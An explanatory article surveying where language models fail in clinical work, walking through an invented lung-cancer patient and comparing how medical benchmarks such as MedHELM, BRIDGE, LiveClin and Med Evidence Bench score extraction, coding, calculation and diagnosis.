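# Where language models fail in clinical work: documentation, imaging and pathology, and differential diagnosis

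## What are the clinical tasks, and how are models scored on them?

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text that can answer questions and follow written instructions. Doctors already use such models at work. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, and about 16% used ChatGPT for clinical questions.

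Clinical work is a series of different tasks, and a model that does well at one can do poorly at the next. Researchers look for these weaknesses with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A model's score depends on the rule as well as the cases.

### One patient, several tasks

A 63-year-old woman, invented for this example, has coughed for three months and lost seven kilograms. Her record contains sixty pages of notes from three clinics, which mention that she smoked until 2015, takes a blood thinner and had a clear chest X-ray four years ago. Structured extraction turns free text like this into defined fields, such as smoking status or current drugs. Named entity recognition is a narrower task that marks each mention of a drug, disease, test or other listed item. The sentence "no tuberculosis, but her father had it" shows the difference.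 Named entity recognition only has to mark the word "tuberculosis", while structured extraction has to record a "no" in the patient's own history and a "yes" in her father's.

A CT scan then shows a three-centimetre mass in her right lung. The radiologist looks at the scan and writes a report, and the lung specialist works mostly from that report. Image interpretation means drawing conclusions from the image itself, while report interpretation means drawing them from only the written description of an image or specimen. The same distinction applies to the biopsy, because a pathologist examines the slide under a microscope and everyone afterwards reads the pathologist's report. Only a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images or other non-text input, can attempt image interpretation.

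Before the biopsy result arrives, the specialist draws up a differential diagnosis, a usually ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Lung cancer goes at the top, followed by tuberculosis, a fungal infection, lymphoma and a tumour that has spread from elsewhere. The biopsy shows adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. This becomes the final diagnosis, the single condition the specialist settles on once the results are in, and treatment is based on it.

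A good differential diagnosis has to be broad, because it must keep dangerous conditions under consideration until tests rule them out. An emergency physician makes this point in *57 Healthcare Professionals Told Us What They Need from AI* (Hassaan and Kavanagh, 2026). In her experience, models favour the most probable diagnosis. A model has got "the statistics right and the medicine wrong" if it correctly attributes chest pain to a strained muscle but never rules out a tear in the aorta.

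### Reading a report and reading an image

Many benchmarks described as "radiology" or "imaging" tests contain no images. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used 1,933 cases from Eurorad, a library of radiology case reports, and gave sixteen models the clinical history and written imaging findings but no scans. GPT-4o did best, with the correct diagnosis among its top three suggestions in 79.6% of cases. The radiologists who wrote the findings knew the diagnosis, and Kim and colleagues concede that the radiologists' wording may have helped the models. *Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis* (Jung, Phillipi and colleagues, 2025) also presented 164 paediatric radiology cases as text. Other tests combine image and text-only questions in one score. In the radiology training exam used in *Comparative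 Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, 2026), 42 of the 106 questions were text-only.

A model given an image may still get the answer from the wording of the question. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* covers 233 image questions from Japan's radiology board examination. OpenAI's o3 answered 72% of them correctly with the images, and the best text-only score, also from o3, was 67%. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that a medical model given only the question text scored 55.3% on chest X-ray questions, higher than two multimodal systems that had the X-ray. In *Performance of multimodal large language models*, Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) instead removed the context from 208 image questions, on which ChatGPT-5.1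 scored 75.5%. This isolates image interpretation, although a working radiologist would rarely choose to read a scan without context.

Interpreting reports is as much a skill as interpreting images, and probably more useful to most doctors. Hassaan and Kavanagh asked 47 clinical staff for prompts they would give an AI assistant. Outside radiology and pathology, the prompts almost never required a model to look at an image; they called for combining findings from existing reports with laboratory results and notes. This was a small convenience sample, and the surveyors' employer, Scale, builds AI evaluations. Still, GPT-4o's score of 79.6% on Eurorad descriptions is evidence only of how well it could interpret a radiologist's report, not the scan itself.

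### From exam questions to separate tasks

For years the standard test of a medical model was an exam written for people. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on exam-based benchmarks. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A licensing exam is a proxy for a person's readiness to practise, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it is a proxy for a model's readiness.

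MedQA has also run out of room. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran current models in September 2026, and the best of them, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, both scored 94.7% against 87% for human experts. Twelve models, some of them small, all gave the right answer to 47% of the 3,076 questions in four benchmarks, and such questions no longer separate one model from another. (On MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams, experts still led by 90% to 83.8%.)

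When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall may come from questions that make little sense without their options. However, the lead of each developer's larger model over its smaller one also grew, from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points, so the multiple-choice format had understated the differences between them.

The broadest check of exam scores against clinical tasks is Kim and Yoon's *Questioning Our Questions* (BioNLP workshop, 2025). They collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies and compared each model's exam scores with its clinical results. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. MedQA had the highest correlation with clinical results of any benchmark, at only 0.59. The medical exam benchmarks correlated with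 one another at 0.79 on average.

The correlation varied widely by task, from 0.80 for treatment and 0.70 for diagnosis to 0.48 for overall patient management and 0.28 for information extraction. A hospital choosing a model for extraction would therefore learn little from the exam ranking, though the low correlation doesn't show whether models extract well or badly.

These numbers are rough. The average task in the collection compared only 3.6 models, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three models cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The extraction figure comes from 13 tasks. Two thirds of the "clinical" evaluations were multiple choice, although the correlation was not much lower (0.55 against 0.60) where people had rated the answers. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically. Their collection stops in January 2025, before models that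 reason at length had entered the literature, so the result describes the generation of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Scores vary between tasks, which is a good reason to report them separately, and newer benchmarks increasingly do. For example, OpenAI's HealthBench Professional covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research as distinct areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (2026).

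### Scoring an extraction

Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's tumour, and a model has to fill in a 25-field registry form from the pathologist's report. The report gives values for ten of the fields. The model gets eight of these right, leaves one blank and enters the wrong tumour size in the other. It also invents values for two of the fifteen fields that the report does not cover, and correctly leaves the other thirteen blank.

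| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct fields, blanks included, out of all fields | 21/25 = 84% |
| Precision | Correct values out of all values the model entered | 8/11 = 73% |
| Recall | Correct values out of all values in the report | 8/10 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 76% |

Accuracy looks best because it counts fields correctly left blank as right answers. A model that returned an empty form would have an accuracy of 60% and a recall of zero. Real reports can also leave fields blank. Of the 1,113 mouth cancer reports in Mallick and Roy's *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026), 711 gave no tumour thickness, so a program that always left that field blank would be right 64% of the time. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), on ultrasound reports with 185 fields each, also counts a matching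 "not mentioned" as correct, and a human research assistant scored 98.4% by that rule.

F1 can hide which kind of error a model makes. In *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (Pathak, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models filled in 13 fields from 53 lung pathology reports. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, entered 619 correct values and 115 false ones, and missed 33. It entered false values more often than it missed correct ones, so its precision (0.843) was lower than its recall (0.949). Its F1, which combines the two, was 0.893.

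Scores also depend on what counts as a match. Conventional scoring of named entity recognition requires a model to extract the exact text of every mention. Pathak and colleagues instead merged repeated mentions, treated "G2" and "moderately differentiated" as the same grade, and did not penalise certain negative findings that their annotators had left unmarked. Stricter matching can mark right answers wrong. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, "the entire limb" was marked wrong because the key was "entire_limb". After the developers turned one such item into multiple choice, the share of models with the right answer rose from 0% to 96%. Either the original scoring had rejected correct answers, or the options made the item easier.

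### Rubrics and model judges

Unlike a registry field, a plan for the patient's next tests has no single right answer, and two good doctors would write it differently. Benchmarks score open-ended answers like this with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each judged met or not met. Criteria can carry points, including negative ones. For example, a rubric for our patient might give 5 points for putting lung cancer first, 3 for recommending a biopsy and 2 for mentioning tuberculosis, and subtract 4 for claiming that the cancer has spread, which nothing in her scan supports. An answer that meets the first two criteria but also makes the unsupported claim would score 4 out of 10, instead of the 8 it would get without the penalty.

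Rubrics of this type can be very large. OpenAI's HealthBench has 48,562 physician-written criteria for 5,000 health conversations, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). In the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026), scoring a single answer can involve up to 30 rubric decisions. *EvidenceAgentBench* also mentions two company benchmarks, one on interpreting pathology reports and one on trial documentation, in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the gap between the leading models.

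Doctors cannot grade at that scale for every new model, so most benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer meets each rubric criterion. The natural check is to compare the judge's decisions with those of physicians, but physicians sometimes disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician judgements from HealthBench and found disagreement on 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline answers. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met") was 0.709.

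Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) came to a similar result in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, using ten physicians, nine model judges and 3,800 questions. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.694, against 0.709 for the physicians. But four of the five models that also answered the questions scored their own answers higher than judges from other model families did. The same bias may have affected the Eurorad study. Its judge, Llama-3-70B, matched the radiologists' verdict in 123 of 140 test cases, but it was also one of the models being tested and finished second with 73.2%.

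Two credible judges can also score the same model differently. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 as judge with Gemma-4-31B, which agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. Under the new judge, gpt-oss-120b scored 6.4 points below OpenAI's published result on one part of HealthBench, but the new judge was more lenient on the more specific criteria. *MeditronFO* now compares models only under a single judge.

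### When every part must be right

The harshest common rule is all-or-nothing scoring, which gives credit only if every part of an answer is right. If an answer has n parts, each right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is pⁿ. With ten parts per answer, a model that gets 95% of parts right would earn credit on about 60% of answers, and one that gets 85% right would earn credit on about 20%.

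Mallick and Roy report both kinds of score for the same 25 fields, from runs in October 2026. The middle column below shows pⁿ calculated from their figures.

| Model | Fields correct | Perfect reports expected if errors were independent | Perfect reports observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 98.6% | 70% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.8% | 12% | 5.7% |
| Tev1 4B | 91.7% | 11% | 10.0% |
| Nimble 9B | 86.2% | 2% | 1.8% |

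The formula pⁿ predicts the share of perfect reports well, with one exception. Qwen3.5 9B and Tev1 4B are equally accurate on individual fields, but Tev1 produced nearly twice as many perfect reports. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every field is equally hard. Qwen got one field, a pattern of tumour invasion, right in only 40% of reports, so at most 40% of its reports could be perfect. Errors concentrated in a few difficult reports raise the share of perfect reports instead.

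Scores for diagnoses also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose the reference list for our patient contains the specialist's five conditions, and a model lists lung cancer first and names three of the others, but omits the fungal infection. The answer is correct under the Eurorad rule, which requires only that the true diagnosis be among the top three. A rubric with equal points for each condition gives it 80%, and all-or-nothing scoring gives it zero. Scores under different rules cannot be compared directly, and a sharp drop in a model's score from one benchmark to the next may only reflect a change of rule.

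## Do benchmarks that span clinical work agree on the weakest tasks?

Five broad evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 compare language models across many kinds of clinical work. Two find that models are weak at assigning diagnosis and billing codes, and two find that they are weak at calculation. The rankings conflict on extraction and diagnosis, and much of the conflict comes from differences in how the benchmarks score answers.

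### Notes, extraction and codes

MedHELM covers the widest range of work. Its developers, led from Stanford University, sorted 37 smaller benchmarks into five categories and had 29 clinicians review the grouping. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) gives results for nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

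| Category | Example of a task | Scores of the nine models (0–1) | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Writing care instructions | 0.76–0.89 | Model jury on five benchmarks, fixed answers on three |
| Clinical note generation | Writing up a visit | 0.74–0.85 | Model jury on all six |
| Clinical decision support | Diagnosis, treatment planning | 0.63–0.77 | Fixed answers on ten, model jury on two |
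| Medical research assistance | Querying a patient database | 0.65–0.75 | Fixed answers on all six |
| Administration and workflow | Billing codes, referrals | 0.53–0.63 | Fixed answers on all five |

Administration came last for every model. The developers suggest that administrative work relies on data that models never saw in training, but the scoring method could also explain the result. In the two highest-scoring categories, most of the marks come from three language models that rate each answer on a five-point scale for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Their average ratings were 4.74 to 4.97 for clarity and 3.39 to 3.82 for completeness. A fluent note that leaves out an important finding can therefore still score well, whereas a wrong billing code earns nothing. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.85 for notes and 0.61 for administration, but these scores are on different scales, so the gap doesn't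 show how much worse the model is at administration.

The jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, though neither agreement was high. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians. This check covered only 56 answers from two of the benchmarks.

Comparisons are safer between tasks that share a type of scoring. Among the tasks with fixed answers, models did consistently badly at calculating medical values from patient notes, writing database queries, and assigning codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases that hospitals use for billing and statistics.

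Models are also weak at coding in *BRIDGE*, which uses different data. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on its 87 tasks, which are in nine languages and come from 59 sources of real clinical text, mostly patient records and case reports. The team has since added newer models to its public leaderboard (Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, *BRIDGE*, 2025). In the April 2026 update, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B ranked first with an average of 46.7 out of 100. The table below compares Gemma's scores with those of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on one task of each of the eight types. Both models were given instructions but no examples.

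| Type of task | Example | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC-IV CDM) | 93.0 | 92.5 |
| Inference | Whether a note supports a statement (MedNLI) | 88.4 | 87.4 |
| Named entity recognition | Problems, tests and treatments in hospital notes (n2c2 2010) | 49.7 | 38.2 |
| Semantic similarity | How close two sentences are in meaning (MedSTS) | 46.1 | 54.7 |
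| Event extraction | Findings and their details in Chinese records (CHIP-CDEE) | 37.7 | 26.7 |
| Summarisation | Summary of a hospital stay (MIMIC-IV BHC) | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| Question answering | Patients' online questions (iCliniq) | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| Coding | Diagnosis codes for Spanish case reports (CodiEsp) | 13.0 | 16.4 |

Scores vary too much within a task type for one task to represent it. For example, Gemma's scores for named entity recognition ranged from 29.1 on Spanish cancer texts to 71.5 on Chinese consultations.

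The rows also don't share a scale. Scores for summarisation and question answering measure how much of the wording matches a reference text. A good summary in different words therefore scores low, and a score of 18 on the hospital-stay summaries is not evidence that they were bad. The fifteen highest-ranked models all scored between 13 and 20 on that task, which suggests that the measure barely separates them.

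Coding and entity recognition are easier to compare because both require the model to produce exact items, and models score far lower on coding. On a set of Spanish radiology reports, Gemma-4-31B's scores fell as the answer had to be more precise, from 95.1 for naming the area of the body to 17.0 for the broad ICD-10 chapter, 10.8 for the block within the chapter and 1.2 for the sub-block. The models had to recall codes from memory, whereas a hospital coder would look them up. A model with access to the code book might do much better, but the leaderboard doesn't test that. Its highest-placed proprietary model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so the results don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still struggle with codes.

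The two benchmarks give opposite results for extraction. In MedHELM, the models did best on NoteExtract, which involves extracting specific information from clinical notes. In BRIDGE, the best model on the leaderboard scored only 49.7 for identifying problems, tests and treatments. But a jury graded the NoteExtract answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, while the BRIDGE task, entity recognition, requires a match with every item that the annotators marked. A model that found the right facts could therefore do well on NoteExtract and badly on the BRIDGE task.

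Another result from Wu and colleagues supports this reading. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the overall scores of 91 of the 95 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro rising from 43.8 to 55.5. The team picked the examples at random, so the examples can't have taught the models much medicine. They probably showed what form the answer should take and which items to include. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only 11 of them, and only slightly.

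### Following a case from first visit to follow-up

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows each patient through a series of decisions, whereas MedHELM and BRIDGE treat each task separately. It has 6,605 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, based on 1,407 case reports from the first half of 2025. In one case, a 30-year-old woman has had pain in her left knee for two years. The model first interprets an X-ray, then chooses the next test after an MRI scan, characterises the tumour from a microscope slide and selects a chemotherapy regimen. Twenty months later she has back pain, and the model interprets a scan of her spine. A chest CT then shows that the cancer has spread to her lungs, and the model chooses the next treatment. The model's earlier answers stay in the conversation throughout.

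LiveClin counts a case as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly. The best of 26 models was OpenAI's o3, with 35.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 35.5% and the open model InternVL3.5-241B with 34.4%. GPT-4o scored 14.7%. The models answered a larger share of individual questions correctly. The average case has 4.69 questions, so if errors were independent, o3's score would correspond to about 80% of questions right, and GPT-4o's to about 66%.

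Doctors also found the cases hard. On a sample of 100 cases, chief physicians did best, while o3 and GPT-5 did slightly better than attending physicians. The design may favour o3, because it wrote the questions, criticised its own drafts and screened the results before 239 physicians checked them. o3's lead over GPT-5 is too small to matter, since o3's own score varied between 35.2% and 35.9% over three runs.

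Different types of model made their errors at different stages of a case. Errors by o3 and other leading proprietary models peaked in the middle, when the model had to interpret test results and reach a diagnosis. Open models trained for medicine made more of their errors in the last quarter, during follow-up, although those questions were less complex. GLM-4.1V-9B, a small general-purpose model, made most of its errors early.

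Wang and colleagues attribute the late errors to models losing track of a long conversation, and their data give this some support. When they lengthened the prompt with up to three worked examples, most models' scores changed by less than one percentage point, but the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B fell from 9.2% to 5.7% and MedGemma-27B from 15.6% to 13.5%. Wrong answers from earlier in the case may also have misled the models, because those answers remained in the conversation.

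The early errors could come from misreading images or tables rather than from poor reasoning about the patient's story. In the first fifth of a case, 62% of questions require the model to interpret an image or table, compared with 27.5% in the fourth fifth.

Accuracy also varied by type of input. It was 75.1% on questions with diagrams, 59.6% on those with pathology images and 53.6% on those with biosignals, such as heart tracings. Wang and colleagues report these figures for "models" in general, apparently averaging the eight they examined closely, so the figures don't describe o3 or any other single system. MedGemma-27B, for example, scored 71.4% on biosignals despite its poor results on whole cases. The percentages are for individual questions, so they aren't comparable with the 35.7% for complete cases. They also don't measure image reading alone, because each question includes the patient's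 history.

Some of the close rankings are based on very few cases. On mental and behavioural disorders, o3 scored 68.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 63.2%, which is consistent with 13 and 12 correct out of 19 cases. Models did poorly on cancer, and the evidence for that weakness is stronger because cancer makes up about a fifth of the benchmark.

All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier. Testing newer models requires new cases, because older cases may already be in their training data. In a pilot study, GPT-5 solved 45.0% of cases published during the period its training data covered, but nearly ten percentage points fewer of those published afterwards.

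### Laboratory results

The evaluation with the newest models concentrates on laboratory reports. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems, including GPT-5.6-sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3 and OpenEvidence, on Med Evidence Bench, which has three levels, all in Chinese. The first has 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines. The second has 852 short scenarios that state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. The third has 365 real laboratory reports with little background, and the model has to work out what the problem is.

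Scores fell sharply after the first level, from 0.975–0.997 on guideline questions to 0.292–0.658 on the short scenarios and 0.182–0.447 on the laboratory reports. The score is the share of rubric points that a model earns, and an answer with any safety-critical error earns nothing. Such errors were uncommon, so most of the lost points were for things the answers left out.

To see what a full answer involves, suppose a 60-year-old with fatty liver disease has an AST of 80, an ALT of 64 (both are liver enzymes) and a platelet count of 150. The model should notice that these results bear on liver scarring and calculate an index called FIB-4:

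FIB-4 = (age × AST) ÷ (platelets × √ALT) = (60 × 80) ÷ (150 × 8) = 4.0

It should then find the guideline for interpreting the number. A common rule is that values above 2.67 indicate probable advanced scarring. Finally, it should apply the rule to this patient and recommend a next step, such as a scan to measure liver stiffness.

On the real laboratory reports, the ten systems averaged 0.770 for identifying relevant information, 0.392 for calculation, 0.366 for applying evidence, 0.165 for matching findings to evidence and 0.160 for recommendations. At first sight, models seem to recognise abnormal results but are poor at recommending what to do about them.

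The rubric accounts for part of this. To earn points for matching evidence, an answer had to state the relevant rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, but the prompt requested only an interpretation of the case. A correct answer that cited nothing would lose those points, and one that relied on an equivalent international guideline might lose them too. Every system scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which suggests that missing knowledge of the rules doesn't explain the low matching scores. The low scores for recommendations are harder to explain this way. Even the best system at this stage, GPT-5.6-sol, earned only 0.246, though a request for an interpretation doesn't clearly include a plan.

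Results also differed by type of laboratory problem. The mean score was 0.140 for disorders of water, electrolytes and acid-base balance (the balance that keeps the blood from becoming too acidic or too alkaline). For tumour markers, substances in the blood that can point to cancer, it was 0.142, and for autoimmune diseases 0.023. The evidence behind these numbers is uneven:

- The acid-base group has 54 reports, and all ten systems scored between 0.083 and 0.210. This is the best-supported weakness of the three.
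- The tumour-marker group has only 18 reports, though again every system scored low, between 0.102 and 0.195.
- The autoimmune group has six reports, too few to rank the category.

Laboratory reports varied in difficulty. The same systems scored between 0.667 and 0.861 on acute pancreatitis. On kidney disease, with 41 reports, scores ranged from 0.121 to 0.772, so the choice of system mattered more than the category. The rule about naming a source applied to all the laboratory reports, so it cannot by itself explain why scores on acid-base disorders were so far below those on pancreatitis, although the mix of criteria may have differed.

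When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more detail, scores rose by about 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. Adjusting for length did not change how the systems ranked on laboratory reports. The model judge agreed well with physicians overall (macro F1 of 0.930), but less well on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly (0.848), which was also where physicians disagreed most with one another. No physicians took the test, so we don't know how a good doctor would score.

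### Omissions and other errors

*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (JMIR AI, 2026) classifies errors as well as counting them, to show what went wrong when a model scores low. The study tested ten models, including GPT-4, on the Chinese benchmark MedBench between June and December 2024. Three experts agreed on a label for each of 11,909 wrong answers.

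| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Omission: the answer leaves out a required point | 39.7% |
| Causal reasoning: the answer infers too much or too little | 17.1% |
| Hallucination: the answer contains invented content | 16.1% |
| Format mismatch: the answer ignores the required layout | 11.0% |
| Four other types, including contradictions and missing answers | 16.2% |

Omissions were the largest group, but they are easy to find because MedBench scores open answers by the share of required points they include. When asked for the signs of intestinal tuberculosis, the model named fever, night sweats, weight loss, abdominal pain, diarrhoea, constipation and an abdominal mass, but not anaemia, which was on the list. The experts classed this as an omission, though a doctor might consider the answer incomplete rather than a failure.

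The kind of error depended on the task. Hallucinations made up 64% of errors when models generated medical text and 23.4% when they answered knowledge questions. In complex reasoning, 858 of 891 errors were omissions. The paper's abstract calls this a "96.3% omission rate in critical reasoning tasks", but the figure is a percentage of errors, not of all answers.

The paper doesn't make clear how often the models made such errors. It gives 891 as both the number of complex reasoning responses and the number of errors, yet reports an accuracy of 0.72 for that category. Its figures for the other open-answer categories have the same problem. The proportions of error types are usable, but they can't be used to calculate how likely an answer is to contain an omission or a hallucination.

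Format mismatches should be considered separately because they may have little to do with medicine. In one entity-recognition task, the prompt specified nine headings, and the model found a gene and a disease but put the gene under a heading that wasn't one of the nine. A doctor reading the answer would still see the gene, but a program that reads only the specified headings would miss it, so the mistake matters for a registry or database.

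### Comparing the rankings

Calculation is the other weakness that appears in more than one benchmark. Models did badly at it both in MedHELM, where the task says what to calculate, and in Med Evidence Bench, where they first had to realise that a calculation would help. The Med Evidence Bench results include systems from 2026, but a low score there may mean that a model never attempted the calculation, not that it got the arithmetic wrong.

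Models appear strong at diagnosis in BRIDGE and weak at it in LiveClin, but the two benchmarks test it differently. Gemma-4-31B's score of 93.0 in BRIDGE is for classifying written hospital records. LiveClin offers ten plausible options at each step, often requires the model to interpret an image, and draws 84% of its cases from conditions that physicians judged rare. LiveClin also finds that strong models make most of their errors around diagnosis. That finding compares stages within a case, so it doesn't show that these models diagnose worse than other models or doctors.

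Models did best on knowledge questions in both Chinese benchmarks. MedBench's ten models reached an accuracy of 0.86 on them, against 0.71 for understanding medical language, and the ten systems in Med Evidence Bench scored almost perfectly on guideline questions. But the knowledge questions were largely multiple choice or had short lists of expected points, while the harder tasks required longer answers or exact output. Because the formats differed, these scores are not firm evidence that models know medicine but cannot apply it.

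A low score doesn't show that models are worse than physicians at a task, because the task may be hard for everyone. Of the five evaluations, only LiveClin had physicians answer the same questions under the same conditions as the models, and there the best models came close to senior doctors. The benchmarks include no such comparison for coding, calculation or acid-base disorders.

| Benchmark and age of models | Weakest task | Strongest task | Input | Scoring rule |
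|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM, 2024 to early 2025 | Administration; among single tasks, coding, calculation and database queries | Patient communication for most models; among single tasks, extraction from notes | Text, including patient records | Exact match or a similar rule for fixed answers, model jury for free text |
| BRIDGE, up to April 2026 | Assigning ICD-10 codes | Inference and some classification tasks, including diagnosis | Real clinical text in nine languages | Correct labels, exact items or shared wording, depending on the task |
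| LiveClin, 2024 to 2025 | Diagnosis for leading models, follow-up for open medical models; by input, biosignals | By input, diagrams | Text, images and tables | All-or-nothing for cases, share of correct questions for inputs |
| Med Evidence Bench, 2026 | Recommendations and matching evidence; by category, autoimmune (six reports) and acid-base disorders | Guideline questions | Chinese text and laboratory reports | Rubric points, with zero for any safety-critical error |
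| MedBench, 2024 | Understanding medical language | Knowledge questions | Chinese text | Accuracy for multiple choice, recall of listed points for open answers |

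## Why do models lose facts when they turn clinical notes into structured data?

MedHELM and BRIDGE report different results for how well models extract facts from clinical notes. Their scores also combine several kinds of mistake. A model may overlook a fact, attach it to the wrong tumour, or write it in a format that a database rejects. These mistakes have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another.

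### One report, seven errors

Suppose the 63-year-old woman with lung cancer has surgery, and the pathologist writes this report:

> History: squamous cell carcinoma of the skin, 2012. Right upper lobe: invasive adenocarcinoma, 3.2 cm. Separate benign nodule, 0.8 cm. No invasion of the pleura. Lymph nodes: hilar, 1 of 3 involved; subcarinal, 0 of 4 involved.

The pleura is the lining of the lung. Hilar nodes lie at the root of the lung, and subcarinal nodes lie below the fork of the windpipe. The table shows how a model could get each field wrong.

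| Field | Correct value | Wrong value | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histology (tumour type) | Adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Recorded an old cancer as the current one |
| Tumour size | 3.2 cm | 0.8 cm | Took the size of the benign nodule |
| Tumour size | 3.2 cm | "just over three" | Wrote words where the field accepts a number |
| Invasion of the pleura | Absent | Present | Overlooked the "no" |
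| Invasion of blood vessels | Not stated | Absent | Treated silence as a negative finding |
| Nodes involved | 1 of 7 | 1 of 3 | Missed the second group of nodes |
| Stage | IIB | IB | Ignored the involved node when applying the staging rules |

The report doesn't give a stage, so the model has to derive it. Doctors stage lung cancer with the TNM system, in which T describes the tumour, N the lymph nodes and M any distant metastases. Under the eighth edition, a tumour of more than 3 and up to 4 cm is T2a, and cancer in a hilar node on the same side as the tumour is N1. With no distant metastases, T2a and N1 give stage IIB. The seventh edition put the same combination in stage IIA, so the correct stage also depends on which edition the registry uses.

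This pathology report doesn't mention metastases, so evidence of their absence has to come from scans. Such gaps are common. *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification* (2025) uses about 800 breast cancer reports but tests models only on T and N, because M was undetermined or unavailable for most of them. A model that filled those gaps with "no metastases" would be adding a favorable finding that the reports don't support.

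Models also have trouble with negative and uncertain findings in real notes. *CaseReportBench* (2025), a test on published case reports, lists recognizing negative findings as one of the models' limitations. Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalBench*, describe a heart scan report in which a heart attack "cannot be excluded" but is less likely than another condition. GPT-5 accepted "old myocardial infarction" (a past heart attack) as one of the patient's diagnoses.

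Studies differ on whether models more often miss facts or add false ones. Truveta, a US health data company, found that most of its cancer-staging model's errors were omissions, and that the model did better on pathology reports than on clinical notes or imaging reports. In the lung pathology study by Pathak and colleagues, every language model entered false values more often than it missed correct ones. The researchers may have encouraged this by prompting the models for every labelled statement in the report, including those outside the 13 fields.

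The annotators' habits also affected the scores. On invasion of the pleura, the five language models had F1 scores of only 0.31 to 0.35, while a smaller model trained on the same annotators' work scored 1.00. Pathak and colleagues explain that annotators often skipped negative findings, so a language model that correctly entered "not identified" got no credit, whereas the smaller model had learned to skip them too. This can't fully explain the gap, because the scoring was designed not to penalize such entries.

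On other fields, the best language model for each scored 0.99 for histology and stage, but only 0.85 for tumour size and 0.77 for the number of involved nodes. For stage, the models may only have had to copy the T and N codes, which pathologists often print in reports on removed tumours. Pathak and colleagues instead present the stage result as evidence that models can combine T, N and M.

### How close models come to human annotators

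The broadest recent test of extraction from reports is *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025). The team ran 15 open-weight models, which hospitals can download and run themselves, on 4,060 pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. The reports covered six groups of diseases, including melanoma, liver tumours and dementia. The team prompted each model in six ways, from a bare instruction to a "prompt graph" that splits the task into linked smaller questions.

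For four of the six disease groups, they also measured how often human annotators agreed with one another before settling on a final answer. The best model's average score was close to human agreement in all four. For melanoma, for example, the model scored 0.81 and human agreement was 0.76, while for brain scans the figures were 0.85 and 0.88. Individual fields varied much more.

| Field | Best model and prompt | Agreement between annotators |
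|---|---|---|
| Amount of tumour in the sentinel lymph node (melanoma) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Melanoma thickness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Tumour location (soft-tissue tumours, English) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Any brain infarct (area killed by a blocked vessel) | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Number of infarcts in the cerebellum | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Dead tissue in the tumour (sarcoma, Czech) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
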